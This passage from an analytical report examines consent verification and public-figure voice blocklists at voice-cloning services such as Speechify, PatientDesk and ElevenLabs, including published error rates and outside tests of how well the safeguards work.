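| Microsoft | Must match a fixed statement with names filled in | Compares the reading with the training audio | Accepts uploads | Statement names the customer; customer must supply an explanation |
| Google | Requires a fixed sentence; checking not stated | Not stated | Accepts uploads | Sentence names Google |
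| OpenAI | Must match a fixed sentence | Compares the reading with the sample | Accepts uploads | Sentence names OpenAI |
| Hugging Face demonstration | Must match a generated sentence | Clones the reading itself | Recommends microphone only | Sentence names the cloning model |
| Resemble AI | Not stated | Compares the reading with the dataset | Asks for a real-time recording | Not stated |

Microsoft and OpenAI describe the most complete checks on wording and identity, and Hugging Face does the most to rule out an old recording. The last column shows only what the speaker could learn.

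None of the five gives a false acceptance or false rejection rate in these accounts of its consent procedure, so a customer can't learn from them how often the check would mistake one speaker for another, or how much more often it would do so in a noisy room. PatientDesk, a much smaller company, has published measured rates for its own check. Microsoft does publish targets for how closely a clone should resemble the speaker. It recommends having more than 20 judges compare at least 40 pairs of real and synthetic recordings, and aiming for an average similarity score above 4 out of 5.

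## Speechify's move from stated to verified consent

Speechify is best known for an app that reads text aloud. It also sells voice cloning, both in its own products and through an API that lets other companies' software send it requests. In March 2025, Consumer Reports found that Speechify was one of the four services relying on self-attestation. During 2026, Speechify replaced the consent rule in its API with a check on recorded speech.

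### A name and an email address

Under the old rule, a developer cloning a voice sent Speechify a sample of it and the speaker's full name and email address. The name and email address were the consent record, and the API rejected requests without them. As late as August 2026, Speechify told developers that this requirement meant "a voice is only ever cloned with authorization". Its *voice cloning ethics* page described consent as "enforced by design".

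The developer had to enter the speaker's name and address, but neither page mentions Speechify writing to the speaker to ask whether they had agreed. The rule was still self-attestation. Speechify was more open about this in an older guide, *Instant Voice Cloning*, which asked customers to confirm that the voice belonged "to you or to someone you represent".

The record may still have been useful, since a genuine address would have let Speechify contact the speaker and a false one might later help show that the customer had lied. Speechify also limited cloning through the API to paid plans, which made customers easier to trace. But the rule did not depend on what was in the recording.

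### The complaint of July 2026

Students at UCLA Law School's Information Policy Lab prepared the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) against Speechify, dated 27 July. The federation, an association of US consumer groups, argued to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general that the company's practices were unfair and deceptive. Although the document is titled a draft, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) announced the same day that it had filed the complaint.

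The team tested free and paid tiers of Speechify's standard product and Speechify Studio, a separate product for making voice-overs. Studio offered cloning on plans advertised from $19 a month and needed between 5 and 60 seconds of audio. The team tried the voices of a private individual and a public figure who had not licensed theirs to Speechify, and report that Studio had no safeguard for either.

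Studio displayed a script for the speaker to read. The user then entered a name and ticked a box declaring that they had the right to the voice. The federation alleges that Studio never compared the recording with the script. When the testers supplied an existing recording with different words, Studio accepted it. They concluded that the service checked neither the wording nor whether a live person was speaking. Users could also upload a file instead of reading the script.

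The complaint doesn't include the number of attempts, but even one success is strong evidence that the service wasn't effectively checking the wording. A working comparison between a transcript and a script should almost never pass an unrelated passage. As with the replay at Resemble AI, a single success is weaker evidence about whether the service tested for live speech.

The federation calls Studio's script a false safeguard, but Speechify may have displayed it to get enough clear speech, in which case the company had no need to check the words. Speechify's developer guides include a passage about a "storytelling rollercoaster" for people who need something to read while recording a voice sample. Users could still reasonably have taken Studio's script for a consent check, especially as it came just before the declaration.

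The complaint makes several other allegations about the product. Users needed only an email address to open an account. They had to affirm that they were not submitting the voice of a celebrity or political figure, yet Studio cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech. Speechify's marketing said customers could "clone anyone's voice in seconds", and its free product could use voices cloned in Studio. The testers also had cloned voices read typical scam messages and reported that Speechify gave no warning. According to the complaint, Speechify had not replied to Consumer Reports' questions during the 2025 test.

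Speechify does not appear to have responded publicly to the complaint, so the allegations remain one side's account. Neither the Federal Trade Commission nor any state attorney general appears to have announced action on the complaint.

### The new check, step by step

Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, a guide for developers still using the old method, explains the replacement. The developer's software now makes two requests instead of one. It sends the first, which includes the speaker's full name, when the speaker is ready to record. Speechify replies with a phrase and an identifier, which together form a single-use challenge that soon expires and works only for that developer's account.

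The speaker then reads the phrase aloud. Speechify's *Create Voice* reference page specifies a recording of 5 to 30 seconds. The second request contains this recording, the identifier, and a separate voice sample of 10 to 30 seconds. Speechify transcribes the reading, compares the transcript with the phrase it issued, and compares the reader's voice with the voice in the sample. If both match, it makes the clone from the sample and keeps the reading as evidence of consent.

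The new phrase guards against old recordings, as in Hugging Face's demonstration, and Speechify adds a deadline. Each reading can authorise only one clone. Even a refused attempt uses up the challenge, so the speaker gets a new phrase for each try.

Unlike that demonstration, Speechify uses separate recordings for consent and cloning. Customers can therefore clone a voice from a good recording they already have, but poor audio can now make an honest reading fail the comparison of words or the comparison of voices. If 5% of honest readings failed each comparison and the failures were independent, 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, would fail at least one. In practice the total would probably be lower, because the same background noise can spoil both comparisons and make the failures overlap.

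The developer still types the speaker's name, as under the old rule. Matching the voices can show that the person who read the phrase is probably the person in the sample, but not that the name is theirs. A wrong name matters less for consent itself, since the owner of the voice has still agreed, but in a later dispute the record could identify the wrong person.

Speechify's new consent record is much better evidence that the speaker agreed, but it no longer includes the speaker's email address or any other way to reach them. The clone belongs to the customer's account, and the customer controls who can use or delete it. A speaker who changes their mind would have to contact the customer or Speechify.

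### Three reasons for refusal

Speechify gives developers a separate error code for each kind of failed recording, so that their software can tell the speaker what went wrong.

If the words don't match the phrase, Speechify refuses the recording as a phrase mismatch. This protects against old or unrelated recordings, including the kind that the federation's testers say Studio accepted. Honest speakers may also be refused if they misread the phrase or the speech recognition transcribes them incorrectly. Speechify advises having them read again, which means starting with a new phrase.

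A speaker mismatch means the words were right but the voice didn't match the sample. For example, an audiobook producer can't read the phrase on behalf of a narrator, even if the narrator has already agreed by email. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* page explicitly rules out permission relayed this way. The rule is inconvenient for an honest producer, but Speechify would have no easy way to tell a true report of consent from a false one.

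The migration guide's remedy for a speaker mismatch is that the person consenting "must be the one being cloned". This does not help someone who is that person but whose recordings scored too low because of different recording conditions or a voice changed by illness. Reading another phrase may fail for the same reason.

The third refusal covers unusable recordings, meaning silence, too little speech, or a file that Speechify can't read. It keeps the service from judging consent on almost no evidence, and from telling an honest speaker whose microphone failed that they are the wrong person. Speechify doesn't list background noise as a cause, so a noisy recording with enough speech may go on to the other two comparisons, and a speaker who fails one of them might get a misleading explanation.

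### From announcement to switch-off

Speechify introduced the new procedure in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | Speechify requires manual approval for clones on its Simba 3.2 speech model |
| 27 July | The Consumer Federation of America announces its complaint |
| 13 August | Speechify announces the end of the old consent method |
| 16 August | Speechify starts refusing readings in the wrong voice |
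| 13 September | A new API version makes the recorded challenge the standard method |
| 23 September | Speechify switches off the old method for every customer |

Speechify said in its API release notes for 10 July that it would review each clone on Simba 3.2 "while we evaluate stronger safeguards", so it was already considering safeguards 17 days before the federation announced its complaint. Older models could still use clones without approval, and Speechify stopped requiring approval for Simba 3.2 in late August. The company has not linked the new consent check to the complaint, and the timing does not show whether the complaint caused or hastened it.

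Until 16 August, Speechify's new procedure checked only what the speaker said, according to its *API* release notes for that day. An error code for a speaker mismatch already existed, but the system did not return it. A developer could therefore read the phrase, submit someone else's voice sample, and receive a clone. A consent recording from before that date shows that somebody read the phrase, but that person may not have been the one in the sample.

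Customers stay on their existing API version until they choose to move, so the new version alone would not have ended the old method. Speechify switched that method off for all customers ten days later. It normally gives 12 months' notice of such changes. It justified the shorter period by calling cloning without a check on the speaker's agreement "a safety liability", only weeks after telling developers that the same method ensured authorization.

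The deadline seems to have moved more than once. Releasebot's *Speechify Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, includes a September notice setting the switch-off for 7 October. In it, Speechify acknowledged that it had earlier told some customers it would be 1 September. Speechify's current guides all give 23 September.

### Existing voices and other products

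Clones made under the old rule still work, and the migration guide contains no instruction to obtain a recording for them. The consent record for these clones is still a typed name and email address. The new check therefore does not protect anyone whose voice a customer cloned without permission before the switch-off.

It is also unclear whether Speechify added the check to the products named in the complaint. Its documentation covers the API and a web console for the API's customers. Speechify says the console requires a working microphone for the consent reading even when the user uploads the voice sample. But the federation tested Studio and the consumer reading app, which the company describes as separate from the API. Only a new test of Studio could show whether Speechify has fixed the alleged fault.

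Since October, Speechify has also refused API requests to clone voices from certain jurisdictions. It does this before checking consent, so a speaker's agreement makes no difference.

The migration guide says that creating a clone "now proves the speaker agreed". This is a strong claim, because the check depends on speech recognition and voice matching, which both make mistakes. Neither the guide nor the reference page gives a similarity threshold, a false acceptance rate or a false rejection rate.

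Speechify's *Voice Cloning Quickstart* tells developers to plan for "a live speaker at a microphone", but describes no test of whether the speech is live. Either way, Speechify receives an audio file from the developer's software. The expiry time limits how long someone has to prepare a fake, but a good clone might still pass both comparisons.

Senator Hassan sent letters to Speechify and three other companies in April. In the letter to ElevenLabs, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, Hassan asked whether the company required audio read from a unique script and how it ensured that the audio was authentic. Speechify's API now requires a unique phrase, but the quickstart and the reference page do not make clear whether or how Speechify checks that the audio is authentic.

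## PatientDesk's live reading check and its error rates

PatientDesk's check for its "professional" voice clones works much like Speechify's new one, but PatientDesk has published error rates for the voice comparison. The company was founded in 2025 and mainly sells phone and booking software to dental practices. Y Combinator, one of its investors, lists a team of five in its profile *Patientdesk.ai*. Saygili and colleagues describe the check in their paper on Alania-2, the company's Turkish cloning system.

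### A random sentence, read in the browser

PatientDesk has the speaker read a random Turkish sentence aloud in a web browser. The sentence is one of about three million combinations and expires after 15 minutes. Duyu, the company's speech recognition model, must recognise the sentence, and the speaker embedding of the reading must match the recordings uploaded for the clone, with a similarity threshold of 0.45.

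With three million possibilities, an old recording is almost useless. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover logging in to US government services, recommend the same principle against replay. The deadline can be awkward for honest customers, such as an audiobook producer who has to get a narrator in another city to a browser within 15 minutes.

Because the sentence is random, the speaker doesn't say that they agree to anything. Microsoft's, Google's and OpenAI's statements all mention the synthetic voice, but someone could read PatientDesk's sentence without learning about the clone unless the web page explains it. The reading is evidence that the voice's owner took part. PatientDesk relies on the user to confirm that the owner agreed, and requires them to state that they have the speaker's consent. It records this statement with the voice and asks for separate consent to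 the biometric comparison.

PatientDesk never stores the speaker embeddings and deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training. This protects privacy, but if the deletion includes the live reading, the company will have nothing to play back when someone disputes a clone a month later. Speechify keeps its own users' readings as evidence.

### Pending sentences

PatientDesk's API refuses to synthesise any challenge sentence that is still pending. Without this rule, someone could use one of the company's instant clones, which need no live reading, to read the sentence required for a professional clone. On average, instant clones score well above 0.45 for similarity to the real speaker. Saygili and colleagues measured those scores with ECAPA-TDNN, an openly available speaker verification network. They probably used the same network for the check, although they don't say so.

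The rule places little burden on PatientDesk, since each sentence is pending for at most 15 minutes and an innocent customer will hardly ever want the same one. But the company can refuse only requests that reach its own API. It doesn't see the text people send to other services, or to open models on their own computers. The paper claims protection only against readings generated through PatientDesk's service.

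### No live check for instant clones

PatientDesk requires a live reading for professional clones because they reproduce a voice closely. When the team compared both kinds of clone for the same four speakers, similarity scores averaged 0.77 for the professional clones and 0.66 for the instant ones. This is a modest difference to base a consent rule on, given that the team reports that asking a synthetic voice for a different speaking style can lower its similarity to the plain version from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80.

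Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that with instant clones, "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse". The four services Consumer Reports criticised also relied on self-attestation. ElevenLabs divided its products similarly in 2024, verifying voices only in its professional version.

PatientDesk arguably has the live check where it is least needed, on professional clones. A professional clone takes one to five minutes of speech, which a willing speaker can easily provide. Someone copying a stranger may have only a short clip, and PatientDesk accepts as little as three seconds for an instant clone. The company plans to add live verification to instant clones.

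### Eleven false matches

To evaluate the voice comparison, the team used recordings of 13 consenting speakers. They compared 84 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 2,460 pairs from different speakers. At the 0.45 threshold, they report, the check accepts 0.45% of different-speaker pairs and rejects 0.5% of genuine readings. (The threshold and the first percentage share their digits by coincidence.)

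An error rate of 0.45% across 2,460 pairs is about 11 errors. *Best practices in testing and reporting performance of biometric devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) gives a rule of thumb that a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. With 11 errors, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22% to 0.80%, and even that assumes the 2,460 comparisons are independent.

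The comparisons are not independent. Thirteen people form only 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs, so each pair accounts for about 32 comparisons on average. If two speakers happen to sound alike, their recordings will probably match repeatedly. The published figures are consistent with all 11 false matches coming from one such pair, which would mean the check confused 1 pair of people in 78. They are also consistent with the matches coming from 11 different pairs, which would mean it confused 14% of the pairs at least once.

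Speech researchers have known about this problem for years. *Voice Biometrics Security* (2019) warns that an estimated false acceptance rate may be biased if some pairs of speakers have far more trials than others. In *Data Dependency on Measurement*, Martin, Greenberg and Kacker (2011) found that standard errors in speaker recognition tests grew when they accounted for dependence in the data.

The result also depends on who the speakers are. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) reports a test that compared enrolled professional voice actors with 60 voices generated from text descriptions, without cloning anyone. One speaker recognition network matched 11.7% of the generated voices to an actor and another matched 16.7%, but no voice matched an actor on both networks. Each voice could match any of many actors, so these rates aren't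 comparable with PatientDesk's. But the study attributes false matches to how tightly the enrolled voices cluster, and voice actors are likely customers for a professional clone. PatientDesk's check might make more mistakes among actors who play the same kind of role than it did among 13 contributors to a speech corpus.

### The unexplained 0.5%

The reported 0.5% cannot be a simple count of rejections among the 84 same-speaker pairs, because one rejection would be 1.2% and none would be 0%. Saygili and colleagues don't explain the figure. They may have counted a larger set, since one rejection in about 200 readings would give 0.5%. Or they may have fitted a smooth curve to the scores and read the rate off the curve, in which case the rate would depend on the curve's shape where there is hardly any data.

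Suppose the check had rejected none of the 84. Mansfield and Wayman describe a "rule of 3" for tests without errors: after N independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/N. An exact calculation for 84 trials gives

1 − 0.05^(1/84) ≈ 3.5%

So even a perfect result would have been compatible with a false rejection rate seven times the published one.

This bound is also too low, because the 84 pairs come from only 13 people. Some people may have a more variable voice or a worse microphone, so one person's readings tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case, where each person either always passes or always fails, there are effectively 13 trials and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/13), about 21%. The right bound is between 3.5% and 21%, depending on how strongly errors cluster by person.

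The paper also doesn't report how often Duyu wrongly rejects a correct reading, forcing an honest speaker to try again.

### A lenient threshold

The two published error rates are nearly equal, which puts the threshold close to the equal error rate. That is lenient for a consent check, where a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection. NIST observes that systems usually favour a low false match rate, since people who are wrongly rejected can often try again. For biometric login, NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, compared with roughly 1 in 220 at PatientDesk. NIST also limits failed attempts, because each retry gives an impostor another chance, but the Alania-2 paper mentions no such limit.

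If the team chose a minimum similarity of 0.45 because it worked best for these 13 speakers, the check will probably do worse with new ones. But they also usually used 0.45 when filtering synthetic speech for training, so they may have chosen it before the evaluation, which would make the error rates more trustworthy.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless login, certifies biometric systems, including voice recognition. The table compares PatientDesk's evaluation with the requirements for the lowest certification level for login devices in the alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). FIDO applies its limits to the upper end of a confidence interval, so a system's measured error rate has to be somewhat below the limit to pass.

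| | PatientDesk's evaluation | FIDO's lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| People tested for matching errors | 13 | At least 25 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.45% reported | Upper bound below 1% |
| False rejection rate | 0.5% reported | Upper bound below 7% |
| Tests with imitations of the user | None reported | 14 kinds, with 15 people |

PatientDesk could not have met the first of those limits with 13 people, however good its software. When a test has no false acceptances, FIDO divides 1.61 by the number of pairs of people to get an upper bound at 80% confidence. Thirteen people make 78 pairs, so the lowest bound PatientDesk could have reached was 2.1%.

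When a test produces errors, FIDO has the laboratory account for dependence among results from the same person by resampling the people tested. A computer draws people at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the error rate. It repeats this at least 1,000 times and takes the upper bound from the spread of results. PatientDesk could do the same with the scores it already has. The resulting interval would be wide, but more informative to customers than the 0.45% figure.

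These standards don't apply to consent checks. A login system has to withstand attempts day after day, whereas PatientDesk checks a speaker once per clone. NIST doesn't accept voice comparison for login, however low the error rate.

### Real voices in unspecified conditions

The published false acceptance rate counts people who speak in their natural voice and are accepted because they happen to sound like someone else. The FIDO Alliance calls such a person a "zero-effort" impostor and notes that a rate measured this way gives no information about deliberate attacks. PatientDesk's live test also used a zero-effort impostor, a different speaker who read the sentence, scored 0.20, and was rejected within three seconds. This shows that the check was running, but one voice so far below the threshold is little evidence of how the check handles voices that sound alike.

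Saygili and colleagues report no results for synthetic impostors. FIDO's examples of imitations for testing voice systems include replayed recordings and speech from cheap, readily available synthesisers. PatientDesk has its own synthesiser, so it could measure and publish the overall rate at which the voice comparison accepts clones. The rule against pending sentences suggests the company already sees this as a risk.

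The evaluation also has no separate results for noise, compression or any other audio transformation. The 84 same-speaker pairs were "across recordings", which presumably means that the two samples in each pair came from different recordings. That makes the test more realistic than comparing two parts of one recording, but the paper doesn't say whether the recordings differed in microphone, room or date.

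Elsewhere in the paper, the team did test difficult audio, making instant clones from laptop microphone recordings and from recordings with echo, music, background noise or MP3 compression. Noise only 12 decibels quieter than the speech made the cloning model skip between 29% and 49% of the words. Running similar recordings through the voice comparison, with the threshold fixed at 0.45, would have shown how both error rates changed.

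The training software for professional clones uses only stretches of speech more than 15 decibels louder than the background, so very noisy uploads don't become clones. The paper doesn't describe a similar filter for the live reading. PatientDesk's figures don't show how often the check would reject an honest speaker whose reading was noisier than the uploaded recordings.

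## ElevenLabs and the blocking of public figures' voices

Unlike PatientDesk's check, a voice blocklist has to protect people who take no part in the process. ElevenLabs runs the best-documented example, called "no-go voices", which screens each uploaded sample for the voices of people the company considers especially risky to imitate.

### From presidential candidates to celebrities

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire residents received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. According to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*, the caller had made the clone with ElevenLabs, which banned the account and, in February, changed its policy on impersonating public figures.

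At first, ElevenLabs aimed to block the cloning of voices only for people running for president or prime minister, starting with American and British candidates. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reports that journalists could still clone Biden's voice after the company introduced the policy.

The list then grew. Shortly before the US election in November 2024, ElevenLabs said in *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) that it blocked the voices of hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities. An undated version of its help page *What are No-Go Voices?* describes the protected group as political figures, and what seems to be a newer version calls them "prominent public figures". ElevenLabs' most recent account, *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), adds "other widely recognized figures" and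 says the company updates the list in response to current events, user reports and new elections.

ElevenLabs doesn't name the people on the list in any of these accounts, or explain how someone can ask to join it. It also gives no matching method, similarity threshold or error rate. Keeping the names private has some benefit, because impersonators could use a public list to see who isn't on it. But it also means a city mayor or a minor television actor can't find out whether they are protected.

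The list also needs exceptions. ElevenLabs says it has "enabled lawmakers to reclaim their voices", but a list of elected officials would block clones of those lawmakers' voices. The company doesn't describe how a listed person can authorise a clone.

### Verification for professional clones

ElevenLabs also has a consent check, the voice CAPTCHA that it mentioned to Proof News and Consumer Reports. It compares the uploaded sample with a real-time recording of the user reading a script that the software has just generated.

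ElevenLabs' 2026 account doesn't specify which clones require this check. *Verify PVC verification captcha*, an ElevenLabs reference page for developers, describes it only for professional voice clones. The company's safety page also lists "technological verification" as a condition for professional cloning. As at Speechify, the developer's software submits the reading as an audio file, and ElevenLabs doesn't explain how it checks that the speech is live.

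Honest users sometimes fail verification. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* advises users who have run out of attempts to wait 24 hours or ask the support team to look into it. It also recommends that the microphone recording sound similar to the uploaded audio and contain no background noise. Microsoft gives its customers much the same advice.

The blocklist matters most for clones that don't require a voice CAPTCHA, because a working CAPTCHA would stop a stranger from making a professional clone of Biden even if he weren't on the list. When Consumer Reports tested a clone of this kind in 2025, the only consent check was self-attestation by ticking a box. The blocklist therefore gave famous people a protection that others lacked.

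### Eight politicians and six services

The largest public test of blocking is in *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. In May 2024, its researchers tested the six publicly available cloning tools with the most web traffic. They tried to make each tool produce five false statements in the voice of each of eight politicians, a total of 240 tests. The statements included an admission of election fraud and a warning to stay away from the polls because of bomb threats. For each politician, the researchers used about two minutes of audio from a single public video.

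A test counted as a safety failure if it produced a convincing clip and at least two researchers agreed that it could mislead people. By this standard, 193 tests (80%) were failures.

| Service | Convincing clips | Unconvincing clips | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Descript | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Veed | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 1 | 25 |

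ElevenLabs was the only service that recognised any of the voices. It blocked all five American and British politicians (Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Donald Trump, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer) and none of the three from the European Union (Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton). This matches the coverage the company had announced, so the 14 failures probably show who was missing from its list and are weak evidence of how well its software matched voices.

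The 25 blocked tests also covered only five voices, with five statements each. If the software had a fixed chance of missing a listed person, blocking all five voices would show with 95% confidence only that this chance was below 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. The researchers used one video per politician to keep the audio quality consistent. This made the comparison between services fairer, but the tests don't show whether the blocklist would also work on a noisy or heavily compressed recording.

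Descript, Invideo AI and Veed had no blocklist that recognised the politicians, but they asked for a spoken statement. The researchers used synthetic speech to provide it, as Proof News did at Descript and Veed around the same time. Invideo AI also refused the bomb threat statement for two of the politicians, though not consistently.

The 22 unconvincing clips count as successes for the safeguards only if the purpose of a safeguard is to prevent deception. The center wanted to know whether the tools could deceive voters, and a clip that sounds nothing like Macron won't. But no service refused to make those clips, so someone concerned with consent would count them as failures too, which brings the total to 215 of 240, or 90%.

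Aleksandra Pedraszewska, then head of AI safety at ElevenLabs, told Global News that the company was "constantly improving" its safeguards and hoped other companies would adopt similar ones. ElevenLabs also said it was considering adding more voices to its list of blocked voices. According to Global News' *Convincing AI deepfakes of politicians are getting easier, report warns* (2024), Invideo AI said it required consent from the people whose voices it cloned, but did not respond by the deadline to the finding that researchers had got around this requirement. The other four companies did not reply in time.

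There appears to be no later public test of no-go voices with comparable numbers. ElevenLabs has greatly expanded its no-go list since May 2024 but has not said whether it now includes the three European politicians. Speechify, which had failed all 40 tests, still cloned Biden's voice in its Studio product when the Consumer Federation of America's team tried in 2026.

### One upload and a thousand comparisons

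A blocklist compares each upload with every voice on the list, so even a low error rate can produce many false matches.

ElevenLabs has published no error rates, so the following figures are only illustrative. They use PatientDesk's false acceptance rate of 0.45% and an invented list of 1,000 voices. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent upload matches at least one listed voice is

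1 − (1 − 0.0045)^1000 ≈ 98.9%

With 300 voices on the list, it would still be about 74%. A blocklist would refuse nearly everyone at an error rate that may be tolerable for a consent check.

Suppose the service is willing to refuse 1% of innocent uploads. For a list of 1,000, the false acceptance rate of each comparison would then have to be

1 − 0.99^(1/1000) ≈ 0.001%

That is about one in 100,000, or 1/450 of PatientDesk's figure. By the "rule of 3" that Mansfield and Wayman describe, a tester would need about 300,000 independent comparisons without a single error just to confirm such a rate with 95% confidence.

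Most refusals could still be mistakes. If 100 out of every 100,000 uploads contained a listed voice and the service wrongly refused 1% of the rest, it would refuse 999 uploads by mistake and at most 100 correctly. About nine in ten refusals would be wrong, so the service would need to let people appeal.

A stricter similarity threshold would reduce false matches but miss more recordings of the people on the list, especially recordings that have been altered by noise, compression or a change in pitch.

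The share of innocent uploads that match someone on the list depends heavily on whether the comparisons are independent. With an error rate of 0.45% and a list of 1,000 people, an innocent upload produces an average of 4.5 false matches whether or not they are. But the matches may cluster, because someone who sounds like one listed baritone will probably sound like others. If every upload that matched anyone matched 45 people, only one upload in ten would produce a match.

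### Voice actors who sound alike

*A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, the study in which some computer-generated voices matched real actors, gives measurements of this bunching. The researcher collected about 63 hours of speech from 1,168 Japanese actors, cut it into clips of three to four seconds, and compared the clips using eight speech networks. Several of the experiments are close to what a blocklist does, though the study did not test any company's blocklist.

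One test used 65 freelance actors who were not on the list of roughly 1,100. A widely used network trained on English speech, set to the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally frequent, wrongly matched 48.9% of their real clips to at least one listed actor. Each clip matched 3.9 listed actors on average, or about 0.35% of the list, which is close to PatientDesk's error rate. If the matches had been independent, about 98% of the clips would have matched at least one listed actor.

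False matches therefore cluster, and the simple calculation overstates the problem roughly twofold in this case. Refusing half of all innocent customers would still be unacceptable to any cloning service. The true figure may be higher, because many of the freelancers' clips came from YouTube and personal websites, and differences in recording may have lowered their similarity scores with the listed actors.

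A network trained on Japanese voice actors did much better, matching 17.5% of the same clips. ElevenLabs plans to extend no-go voices to other languages, but adding a Japanese politician's name to the list may not be enough if the software has mostly learned to tell English speakers apart.

Another experiment tested a stricter threshold with about 495 actors on the list. When the researcher lowered the permitted rate of false alarms from 5% to 1%, the share of listed actors' clips that were correctly identified fell from 59.6% to 47.4% for the Japanese-trained network and from 19.3% to 11.7% for the English-trained one. A cloning service usually has a sample longer than four seconds and should do better, but it would still miss more listed voices if it allowed fewer false alarms.

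Some of the errors had little to do with the threshold. When the software only had to pick the closest actor from a list that always included the right one, a combination of four networks still chose wrongly for 2.6% of clips. That rose to 13.0% when the researcher excluded matches between clips from the same recording. More elaborate scoring methods reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The researcher attributes the remaining errors partly to how alike trained voices are, and partly to how much each actor's voice varies between narration, dialogue and character roles.

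Using a single threshold for everyone also protects some people better than others. The English-trained network rejected more than 20% of genuine matches for 63% of the actors. It also chose the wrong actor for 24.5% of women's clips and 6.3% of men's. The Japanese-trained network chose the wrong actor for only 2.1% of women's clips and 2.9% of men's, so a provider may be able to avoid the gap by choosing a suitable network. But it would have to measure the errors for women and men separately to know.

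The study recommends separate thresholds for each speaker and human review of uncertain cases. Setting aside the half of the clips with the least certain results reduced the English-trained network's error rate from 13.3% to 4.4%. Reviewers would then have to judge the hardest half, and the study did not test whether they could.

Given these results, a narrator or anyone else who happens to sound like a celebrity might be unable to clone their own voice. ElevenLabs could let them read a new script live and compare the reading with the upload. It already has the means to do this, though it doesn't describe offering it as an appeal for no-go voices. However, a professional impressionist could pass the same check by doing the impression both times.

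### What should count as a match

The recording contains only the impressionist's voice, but listeners might well believe they were hearing the celebrity. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) measures how often people hear two recordings as the same person, regardless of who is speaking. The study collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on 9,800 pairs of recordings. The voices belonged to 100 public figures who speak American English, and most of the clones came from Cartesia's Sonic 3, a commercial system.

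| What listeners compared | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two parts of one recording | 91% |
| Two recordings of one person | 69% |
| A recording of a person and a clone of that person | 59% |
| Recordings of two different people | 26% |
| A recording of one person and a clone of another | 27% |

Listeners heard a clone and its source as different people in 41% of responses, but they also heard two genuine recordings of one person as different people 31% of the time. The 41% therefore doesn't measure how often cloning changed a voice beyond recognition. People sound different from day to day, which easily misleads listeners who don't know a voice well. In 78% of the trials, the listener did not correctly name the first speaker. Voters hearing a president they have listened to for years might judge differently.

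The 26% for different people shows that similar-sounding voices are common among people with similar backgrounds. Tang and Groh always paired speakers of the same sex, a similar age and the same broad accent group, so two people picked at random would probably be easier to tell apart.

They also tested how well eleven speech models predicted the listeners' judgments. The best was Resemblyzer, the openly released model that Resemble AI's chief executive says the company uses for consent. Its similarity scores accounted for 61% of the variation that any model could have explained. But Resemblyzer was much worse than some of the others at determining who was speaking, with an equal error rate of 12%, compared with less than 2% for the best four. At high similarity scores, listeners were less likely to accept a clone than the results for real recordings would predict. A threshold based on how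 people judge real speech may therefore be wrong for clones.

A provider has to decide whether to match voices to enforce consent or to prevent election deception. Consent depends on whose recordings the user uploaded, so cloning Macron without permission violates it even if the result is poor. To prevent deception, the provider has to consider whom the audience will think they hear, because a good impression can do as much harm as a clone.

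ElevenLabs says its no-go voices safeguard restricts clones that "approximate" the voices of public figures, which sounds closer to the second aim. But a blocklist that refused every voice listeners might confuse with a celebrity's would stop many people from cloning their own voices. The first aim is a better reason to refuse a clone automatically. If a voice only resembles a celebrity's, it seems better to have someone review what the user plans to do with the clone.

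### Senator Hassan's request for a success rate

In an April 2026 letter, which the Joint Economic Committee published, Senator Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone a no-go voice it had detected, how many it had stopped while the user was still trying, and how many had succeeded. She also asked for the company's own estimate, as a percentage, of how often its real-time blocking works, a figure missing from all its public accounts.

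ElevenLabs' account of its election safeguards, published that July and updated in October, contains none of these numbers.

A percentage alone could mislead, because a company can count only the attempts it knows about. Suppose users make 1,000 attempts to clone listed voices and the software blocks 900. If ElevenLabs later discovers 20 of the 100 that got through, it might report that it blocked 900 out of 920, or 98%, when the true rate is 90%. Hassan's separate question about successful attempts would help only if the company looks hard for the ones that got through.

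ElevenLabs could get a better estimate by running its own test. It has recordings of the people on the list, or at least data computed from them, and could collect more recordings made in different rooms and on different devices. Using the same threshold as in its live service, the company could measure how many of these recordings it fails to block and how many recordings of ordinary consenting speakers it refuses. It could publish both rates without revealing who is on the list.

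### After publication, and beyond famous people

In September 2026, YouTube added voice to its likeness detection, which looks for people's likenesses in videos that users have already published. ElevenLabs tries to prevent users from making the clone, but only on its own service. YouTube can find clones made anywhere, including with an open model on a home computer.

When a platform searches for clips after publication, people may hear one before anyone finds it. The search also covers only places the platform can look. The fake Biden message reached New Hampshire voters by phone, so searching YouTube would not have stopped it. But false matches can do less harm at this stage, because a person can check a suspected match before the platform removes anything, whereas a false match on a blocklist has already blocked a customer. The reviewer can also consider what the voice in the video says,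 which a cloning service can't know when it receives a voice sample.

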